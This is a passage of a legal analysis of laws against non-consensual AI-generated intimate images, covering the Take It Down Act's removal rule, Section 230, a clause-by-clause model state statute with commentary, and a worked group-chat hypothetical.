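A state could combine these approaches by holding providers of purpose-built sites liable without further proof of fault, and providers of general tools liable only if they ignore a specific problem. Any version would be much stronger if it covered only images made without the depicted person's consent and left the inner thigh out of its definition of intimate body parts.

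### The federal 48-hour rule

Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that mainly host user content to accept requests to remove intimate images, whether authentic or fabricated, that were published without consent. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the publication was non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule, with civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation.

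The rule avoids the problem in *Smith*, because a platform has no duty until it receives a request about a particular picture. The main objection is that requests can be false. A politician's staff could claim that an embarrassing but lawful picture is an intimate one, or a performer's rival could report her licensed videos. US copyright law has a similar notice system, but it lets the uploader dispute a notice and makes people pay damages for knowingly false claims, while the Take It Down Act does neither. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith but penalizes those that unlawfully leave an image up, so a company with thousands of requests and two days to answer them has a strong incentive to delete pictures before checking them.

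The removal rule also lacks the public-concern exception that the act's criminal provision contains. Katie Hill could not have used the rule against the Daily Mail's own website, since the act excludes sites that mostly publish material they select themselves. But she could have asked a social network to delete a user's post of the same pictures, even though a California judge had found them to be a matter of public concern.

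Before the act passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people would abuse the system to censor lawful speech. It also worried that platforms would rely on crude automated filters and that the rule might apply to encrypted messages that a service cannot read. Mary Anne Franks's Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which advocates for victims, supports criminal laws on these images but opposed the removal provision as open to misuse and likely to backfire on victims. It was also concerned that political appointees at the FTC could enforce the rule against companies they dislike and ignore violations by friends. Trump has said he plans to use the act himself.

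Supporters reply that speed matters more here than in copyright because an image can reach a victim's employer within hours. A moderator can usually see at once whether a picture shows a naked person, while deciding whether a song is fair use may take a lawyer. The uploader loses a post but is not punished, and the platform may refuse requests that are incomplete or concern pictures outside the definition. Most big platforms already ban nonconsensual intimate images under their own rules.

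The last reply is only partly right. A platform that deletes a picture under its own policy is making its own choice, but one that deletes it to avoid a federal penalty is responding to the government. The defect is also fairly easy to fix. Congress could add damages for knowingly false requests and require platforms to notify the uploader and restore a picture after a successful appeal, keeping it down until then. These changes would place almost no burden on victims.

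### What Section 230 leaves to the states

A state that wanted to copy the 48-hour rule would face Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 as well as the First Amendment. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. The section overrides inconsistent state laws, including criminal ones. Congress can impose removal duties despite Section 230 because it can override its own statutes.

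In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had put up fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs, and strangers began turning up at her workplace. She repeatedly asked Yahoo to take the profiles down. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo was negligent in failing to remove them, because deciding whether to remove a post is what a publisher does. But it let her pursue a claim that a Yahoo executive had promised to have the profiles removed and had not done so. A state can therefore hold a platform to its own promises, but it probably cannot fine a platform for leaving a user's picture online.

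A company whose software makes the picture has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230. The statute protects a service only from liability for other people's information, and a service that helps create the content is responsible for its share. When a user uploads a photograph of a clothed woman, the software generates the naked body. A court could reasonably conclude that the company helped create the image, though the law on generative AI is unsettled. HF 1606 states that it leaves Section 230 unchanged, and xAI relies only on the First Amendment in its suit, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

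Each side's position on authorship could hurt it if Section 230 came up. Minnesota says users create Grok's pictures, which would help xAI claim the statute's immunity for content created by others. If xAI said the pictures were its own speech, it would have a stronger First Amendment claim but almost no argument under Section 230.

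## A statute drafted clause by clause

Section 230 does not protect a person who posts a picture he made, so a state can punish him without most of the difficulties it faces with platforms. The draft below covers people who disclose synthetic intimate images and assumes that the state keeps a separate law on authentic ones.

Each heading grades the clause. "Tested in court" means that an appellate court has upheld a law on authentic images of adults that contains a clause of similar effect, for reasons that do not depend on the picture being real. "Supported by analogy" means that the best rulings concern something else, such as altered images of children. "Untested" means that the clause has neither kind of support.

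### Clause 1, findings (supported by analogy)

> The legislature finds that realistic fabricated sexual images expose the people shown to humiliation, harassment and loss of work, whether or not viewers believe the images are real. It finds that lawsuits, labels and removal requests have not prevented these injuries, for the reasons given in the testimony filed with this act.

The court in *Boland* relied partly on Congress's findings about the harm that altered pictures do. Hawaii's election deepfake law failed partly because the legislative record did not show that lawmakers had considered any alternative.

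Legislative findings do not bind a court, so the testimony behind them matters more than their wording. If a legislature asserts without evidence that labeled fakes cause harm, a court may strike down its law, as the Supreme Court did with California's restriction on selling violent video games to minors.

### Clause 2, the image (supported by analogy)

> "Synthetic intimate image" means a picture or recording, made or altered by any means, that shows an identifiable person with uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or, for a female past puberty, nipple, or engaged in sexual conduct, if no camera recorded that nudity or conduct and an ordinary viewer would take the picture for a photograph or recording. The body shown need not be the person's own.

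The list of body parts follows the Vermont General Assembly's *Disclosure of sexually explicit images without consent*, and Vermont's supreme court treated the precise definition in that law as a point in the law's favor. The list omits the inner thigh, whose inclusion in Minnesota's ban on nudification tools helped make that ban look overbroad to critics such as Masnick (2026). A full statute would also have to list the acts that count as sexual conduct.

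The realism test and the last sentence have less support. *Hotaling* and *Mecham* treated a real face on a stranger's body as enough, but the faces belonged to children. The realism test leaves out cartoons, but offenders can also use a heavy filter to escape it.

### Clause 3, identifiability (tested in court, except for captions on invented bodies)

> A person is identifiable if someone who knows her would recognize her from the picture, or from information that the defendant added or knowingly passed on with it. A chance resemblance is not enough unless the defendant presented the picture as showing her.

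The laws upheld in Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota require the person depicted to be identifiable, and all three allow accompanying information to identify her. This is most open to challenge when only an attached name links a fake image to a real person, because the defendant can argue that the state is punishing a false statement and should have to prove that somebody believed it. A cautious legislature could drop the reference to information and leave those cases to defamation law.

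### Clause 4, the act (tested in court)

> A person commits an offense if he intentionally discloses a synthetic intimate image to anyone other than the person shown, and clauses 5 to 7 are met. "Disclose" means send, publish or display.

"Display" covers a man who passes his phone around a bar. Justice Garman's objection to the Illinois law applies here, since showing a picture to one friend does much less damage than posting it. But the courts that upheld the laws on authentic images did not require a large audience, and showing the picture to one person, such as an employer, can do the most harm. The clause excludes sending the picture only to the person it depicts, because nobody else sees it. Harassment and threat laws fit that conduct better.

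### Clause 5, consent (tested in court)

> The person shown did not consent to that disclosure. Consent is a free and knowing agreement, which may be oral. Agreeing to the making of an image, or to its disclosure to someone else, is not enough. A person under 18 cannot consent.

All the upheld laws make lack of consent part of the offense, so the prosecution has to prove it. Vermont lawmakers considered dropping this element. At a January 28 hearing of the Vermont House Judiciary Committee (2026), the chair asked who would consent to a disclosure meant to harm them. The legislature kept the element. This draft needs it even more because it does not require an intent to harm, so lack of consent is what distinguishes a crime from a couple's private joke.

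The cost is that prosecutors will lose some cases in which the victim does not testify.

### Clause 6, state of mind (tested in court, except for the last sentence)

> The defendant knew that the person shown had not consented, or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she had not. It is no defense that he believed the image was authentic.

Texas's highest criminal court upheld the state's old law after reading a recklessness standard into it, and the U.S. Supreme Court chose the same standard for threats in *Counterman*. Courts upheld Minnesota's and Indiana's laws with a less demanding standard.

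Civil liberties groups will object that the clause should require an intent to harm. That requirement would make the statute easier to defend against a free speech challenge, but many of the main offenders would escape conviction. No court has considered the sentence about authenticity, but it should survive review because the mistake it covers is not innocent.

### Clause 7, harm (tested in court)

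> The disclosure would cause a reasonable person in her position serious emotional distress, physical injury or financial loss, and the defendant knew of that risk or consciously disregarded it.

Vermont's law has the reasonable-person test, and the Vermont Supreme Court listed it among the features that made the law narrow. The requirement that the defendant be aware of the risk is new. Because it makes the state prove more, it could weaken the law only if it were vague. Naming the injuries avoids the vagueness problem Hawaii had with "electoral prospects".

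Some juries will acquit defendants whose fakes were labeled. That is tolerable, because the state's interest is weakest when jurors see no serious harm.

### Clause 8, exceptions (tested in court, except for the list in (d))

> This section does not apply to a disclosure:
> (a) by the person shown;
> (b) made in good faith to report the image or to get or give help, including a disclosure to police, a court, a school or an online service;
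> (c) for a legitimate medical, scientific or educational purpose; or
> (d) that, taken as a whole, is genuine news, commentary, satire or art, or otherwise concerns a public matter.
> Once the defendant offers some evidence of an exception, the state must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The defendant may ask the judge to rule on (d) before trial.

Vermont's and Minnesota's laws survived free speech review with exceptions for matters of public interest. Part (d) requires considering the whole disclosure because a picture of a naked senator rarely makes a political point without its context. Without the word "genuine", a one-line political caption could excuse any fake. But defendants will argue that the word is vague, and jurors may use it to punish satire they dislike. Pretrial review reduces the danger to satirists but does not remove it.

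The draft needs no exception for public or commercial nudity, because a model's published photographs are authentic and so fall outside clause 2 already.

### Clause 9, disclaimers (untested)

> A label, caption or other statement that the image is fabricated is not a defense. The jury shall disregard it in deciding whether the image looks like a photograph or recording.

California and New York have similar rules in their civil laws, but no appellate court appears to have reviewed them. A defendant would rely on *Falwell* and *Alvarez*. The state would reply that it is punishing sexual exposure, and that part (d) of clause 8 already protects parody.

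This clause stands alone so that a court can strike it and leave the definition in place. Without the clause, a clearly labeled picture would probably fall outside the statute, because the ordinary viewer would see the label. The law would still cover fakes that viewers would mistake for real.

### Clause 10, penalties (tested in court)

> The offense is a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in jail. It is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison if the defendant intended to harass the person shown or acted for profit.

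Minnesota's law uses intent to harass and several other factors to raise the offense to a felony, while Illinois's law carries up to three years in prison without any such factor. Even a misdemeanor is a heavy punishment for thoughtlessly forwarding an image, and the Supreme Court noted in *Reno v. ACLU* that the severity of criminal penalties can silence lawful speakers. The penalties should also be no higher than those for authentic images.

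### Clause 11, severability (tested in court)

> If a court holds any provision or application of this act invalid, the rest remains in force.

In *Reno*, the Supreme Court used a severability clause like this one to cut the words "or indecent" from one provision and keep its ban on obscene messages. The Court would not save the ban on "patently offensive" material, because the text did not separate any constitutional applications from the rest. Courts can decline to sever, as the judge did with California's election deepfake law. Severability therefore works best for parts that the drafter has kept separate, such as clause 9.

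### How three existing texts compare

The closest existing text to this draft is the federal offense that the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) added to section 223 of the Communications Act. The Supreme Court struck down that section's indecency provisions in *Reno*. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *CCRI Model State Law* is a criminal statute whose core is a single sentence. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act* (2018) lets victims sue but creates no crime.

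| Element | Take It Down Act, forgeries of adults | CCRI model law | Uniform act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | A reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic one | A photograph, film or other "visual reproduction" | Must show the plaintiff's body, in whole or in part |
| Act | Knowingly publishing through an online service | Knowingly disclosing, which includes reproducing | Intentionally disclosing to another person, or threatening to |
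| Lack of consent | Required, with no state of mind specified | Known or recklessly disregarded | Known or recklessly disregarded |
| Earlier exposure | Must not have been voluntary in a public or commercial setting | Exception for voluntary exposure in such settings | Image must have been private |
| Public concern | Prosecutors must prove that "what is depicted" is not a public matter | Exception for disclosures in the public interest | Exception |
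| Harm | Intended or caused | None | Plaintiff must have suffered harm |
| Sanction | Up to two years in prison, a fine, forfeiture and restitution | None specified | Damages and court orders |

The federal text has two gaps concerning the defendant's state of mind. The word "knowingly" applies to publishing, and the separate line on consent does not specify what the defendant had to know. A court would probably presume that some awareness is required, as the Supreme Court did in *X-Citement Video*, but clause 6 states the requirement expressly. A defendant could also argue that he did not knowingly publish a forgery because he thought the picture was real. The Act's separate offense for authentic images would not cover him, because the picture was not authentic.

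The federal offense also covers less conduct. It does not cover showing the picture on a printed poster or passing a phone around a room, and a defendant who sent the picture to one friend may argue that he did not "publish" it. But some of its exceptions are better than those in state laws. One protects people who disclose an unsolicited image to get help with it, which would cover much of Garman's hypothetical about the unwanted nude from a date. Part (b) of clause 8 adapts that exception.

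The CCRI model has the simplest treatment of consent, and clause 6 borrows its standard. But the model doesn't mention fabricated images. Its word "reproduction" suggests a copy of something that existed, and it requires that the person's own intimate parts be exposed, so a defendant who used a nudification tool could argue that the exposed parts belong to no real person. A footnote allows legislators to add an expectation of privacy but cautions that the phrase fits hacking cases badly; the phrase would fit synthetic images even worse.

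The uniform act has a similar problem. It defines a "depicted individual" by whose body the image shows. A court might count the face as part of the body, but the act also requires the image to have been private, which an invented scene never was. Utah's legislature passed the *Uniform Intimate Images Amendments* (2026) to enact the uniform act, but a state that adopts it still has to write a separate rule for fakes.

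### Prosecutions under the Take It Down Act

The federal crime took effect when the president signed the law on May 19, 2025, a year before platforms' duty to remove images (*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Eric Goldman's blog). In September 2026, in the first sentencing under the Act, a court gave James Strahler 15 years for offenses involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The Act's maximum is two years for an image of an adult and three for one of a minor, so most of those 15 years must reflect other charges or a large number of counts. The case is weak evidence about the Act, because Strahler could have gone to prison for the threats alone.

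Prosecutors have brought other cases, but no reliable public count seems to exist. In July 2026, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* described a "flurry of prosecutions" and relayed another report's finding that federal prosecutors considered the law useful but that some of their cases raised serious questions. This second-hand account does not show that anyone has gone to prison for protected speech. It is still a reason to write limits into the statute, since the Supreme Court refused in *Stevens* to rely on prosecutors' restraint.

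No court appears to have decided a First Amendment challenge to the criminal offense as of early December 2026. Defendants who also made violent threats are in a weak position to bring one. A better test case would involve a defendant whose only conduct was publishing one labeled fake of an adult.

### Whether Vermont drafted in response to its court

Vermont amended its law in 2026, seven years after its supreme court's final ruling in *VanBuren*. The governor signed the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to sexual extortion* (2026), or H.626, on April 28. Lawmakers paid attention to two rulings, but only one changed the text.

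On January 22, Michelle Childs, the legislature's lawyer, told the Vermont House Judiciary Committee (2026) why the offense requires an intent to harm. The original drafters had expected a First Amendment challenge and added the element to help the law pass strict scrutiny. The court later cited it in *VanBuren*, and the committee had a copy of that decision on file with notes marking the passages on intent. Childs was not sure that removing the element would lead a court to strike down the law. The committee left it in.

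The final law removed "threaten, or coerce" from the list of forbidden intentions only because the bill moved threats into a new crime of sexual extortion. That crime carries up to three years in prison when the victim is an adult and up to 10 when the victim is a minor. Parents of two teenage boys testified for it. Both boys had killed themselves after blackmailers threatened to release sexual images of them. A state adopting this draft should have a similar offense that covers synthetic images, since extortion is unprotected speech whether the picture is real or not.

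*Kilburn v. Simmon*, a ruling on damages, led to new text in H.626. Two young women learned years later that someone had filmed them undressing as teenagers and that the videos were on a pornography site. By Childs's account, it was too late to prosecute, and the Vermont Supreme Court would not allow damages for negligence without a physical injury. Under H.626, a diagnosis of a trauma disorder can count as the injury. The bill also gives prosecutors 40 years to bring charges. The version first introduced, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to voyeurism and disclosure of sexually explicit images* (2026), had proposed six years from the offense or its discovery.

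Vermont lawmakers did not fix the defect that ended the case against Rebekah VanBuren. The law still exempts images from a "place" without a reasonable expectation of privacy. Because it also covers realistic computer-altered images, prosecutors may have to prove an expectation of privacy in a scene that never happened. The legislature had the ruling and could have removed that requirement for synthetic images in one sentence.

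### A crime, a lawsuit or both

In a criminal case the state investigates and pays, which matters to victims who cannot identify an anonymous poster or afford a lawyer. But prosecutors decide whether to bring it, and they must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil suit the victim decides, has a lower burden of proof and can ask for an order to delete the picture. The federal law leaves that second route out for forgeries, since the Take It Down Act created no civil claim, as Rosen (2025) notes. A state should offer both, with a civil clause such as this one, which is supported by analogy:

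> A person shown in a synthetic intimate image may sue anyone who discloses it without her consent if he knew or reasonably should have known that she did not consent. Clauses 8 and 9 apply. She may use a pseudonym. If she wins, the court may order the defendant to delete the image and not to disclose it again. Before judgment, the court may order only a short halt to disclosure of that image, and only after giving the defendant a chance to respond. This clause does not limit any other claim.

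The clause can use a negligence standard because it carries no jail term. Its last sentence addresses a warning that Matthew Valerio, Vermont's Defender General, gave the committee considering H.626. He said that when a legislature writes a civil claim in an area that judge-made law already covers, courts may assume it meant to change or limit the older claims.

Orders to delete or stop publishing are limited by the rule against prior restraint, under which the government may rarely forbid speech before a court has found it unlawful. In the leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. A judge had used it against a Minneapolis paper that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Court reasoned that the state could punish libels after publication but could not suppress future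 issues.

An order after trial is easier to defend, because a court has already judged the exact material. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed an order against repeating statements that a trial had found defamatory, though it narrowed the order before it. A deletion order is narrower still, since it covers one picture and leaves the defendant free to write whatever he likes about the woman.

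An emergency order is riskier because the judge has not yet heard whether the woman consented or the post was satire. Vermont's law allows temporary restraining orders without any special safeguards for speech. Speed matters when a picture is spreading by the hour, so the draft allows these orders but requires notice and a short time limit. A judge who skipped the hearing altogether would invite a challenge under *Near*.

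Seizing a whole website raises the same problem on a larger scale. In June 2026, the Justice Department seized domains that published forged nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September, Manhattan prosecutors seized 12 sites with sexual images of 1,200 people, according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), the Supreme Court held that officials could not clear out an adult bookstore on probable cause alone, before any hearing on whether its stock was obscene. Sites that carry only fakes may not attract much sympathy, but a site that also hosts a discussion forum could.

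Any court order binds the defendant but not strangers who saved copies. For a picture already on a social network, a removal request under the Take It Down Act will usually work faster.

### Making or keeping a picture that nobody else sees

The draft does not punish a person who makes a fake nude and keeps it to himself, though some states do punish creation. Their best argument is that every shared fake begins as a private one, and that a woman who discovers a folder of them on a coworker's laptop has already been wronged. The Second Circuit accepted a version of that argument in *Hotaling*, where the victims were girls.

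The law already punishes possession when the images show children. In September 2026 a federal court in Utah sentenced a man to five years in prison for possessing digitally altered abuse images that police found on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). That result rests on rules about child sexual abuse material, and *Stanley* is an obstacle to a similar offense for images of adults. Enforcing such an offense would also mean searching people's devices for pictures that nobody has complained about.

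Leaving private images out narrows the draft less than it seems to. A forum member who makes a fake for a customer discloses it when he delivers it. If police catch a man uploading one, he has probably committed an attempt. The draft doesn't reach a person who never shows the image to anyone, but a law that jailed him would be untested and very likely to fail free speech review. A legislature that wants to help the woman with the coworker could give her a civil claim for deletion, which is also untested but wouldn't send anyone to prison.

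### One picture in a group chat

Suppose Ryan, Emma and Tyler are college students, all over 18. Ryan takes a photograph from Emma's Instagram page, runs it through a nudification app and sends the result to a group chat of 12 people with the caption "AI is insane". Tyler, who is in the chat, forwards the picture to a friend at another college.

| The state must prove | Against Ryan | Against Tyler |
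|---|---|---|
| The picture is a realistic fake nude of Emma | Emma's testimony and her original photograph | The same evidence |
| He disclosed it intentionally | The message to the chat | The forwarded message |
| Someone who knows Emma would recognize her | Her face, which the app left unchanged | The same, even if the friend has never met her |
| Emma did not consent to that disclosure | Her testimony | Her testimony, since even consent to the chat would not cover the friend |
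| He knew that, or disregarded a substantial risk | He took her photograph without asking | What he had heard, and whether the caption told him the nude was fake |
| A reasonable person would suffer serious harm, and he knew or disregarded that | The audience of fellow students | The wider spread, beyond people who knew about the joke |

Ryan has almost no defense under the draft. His caption does not help him under clause 9, so he would have to challenge that clause. His best argument would be that he was commenting on the power of AI, a public matter. A judge should reject that argument because Ryan could have made the comment without depicting Emma. The crime is a misdemeanor unless the state proves that he meant to harass her.

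The case against Tyler depends on what he knew. The caption suggests that the picture is fake, and few people ask to appear in a fake nude, so a jury could infer that he saw the risk that Emma had not consented. He would have a good defense if Ryan had told him that Emma made the picture herself and wanted it passed around.

Tyler may also have a defense that Ryan lacks. Section 230 protects users of online services as well as the companies, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who reposted someone else's article. Tyler could argue that Ryan supplied the picture, so a state may not treat Tyler as its publisher. The draft cannot remove this defense, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so prosecutors could charge Tyler under the Take It Down Act, but they would have to prove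 that he intended harm or that his message caused it.

If Emma were 16, her consent would be irrelevant under clause 5, and a prosecutor might be able to bring heavier charges under laws on child sexual abuse material. The federal offense for forgeries of minors requires an intent to humiliate, harass, abuse or degrade the child or to arouse someone, and it excludes pictures that already count as child pornography. If Ryan and Tyler were also 16, juvenile court would be the sensible place for either case.

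### The same case without the state-of-mind clause

Suppose the legislature had deleted the first sentence of clause 6 to make convictions easier. Ryan's position would hardly change, but Tyler would be guilty even if he honestly believed Emma had approved the picture, because the state would only have to prove that she had not.

Tyler could bring a strong as-applied challenge under *Counterman* and *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case, because he would face jail without proof that he saw a risk.

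Ryan could bring a facial challenge and use Tyler as his example, much as Casillas relied on careless viewers who were unlike him. Under *Moody*, he would have to show that people like Tyler make up a substantial share of those the law covers. That is harder with fakes than with authentic images, because honest mistakes about consent should be rarer. But the law would also have to pass strict scrutiny, and requiring awareness of the risk is an obvious, less restrictive alternative.

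The state would then ask the court to read the missing standard back in, as Texas's highest criminal court did. That could work because the text specifies no standard, but it would probably fail if the legislature had written "reasonably should have known." Clause 11 would not help the state in either case, because a severability clause lets a court cut words from a statute but not restore a limit that lawmakers took out.
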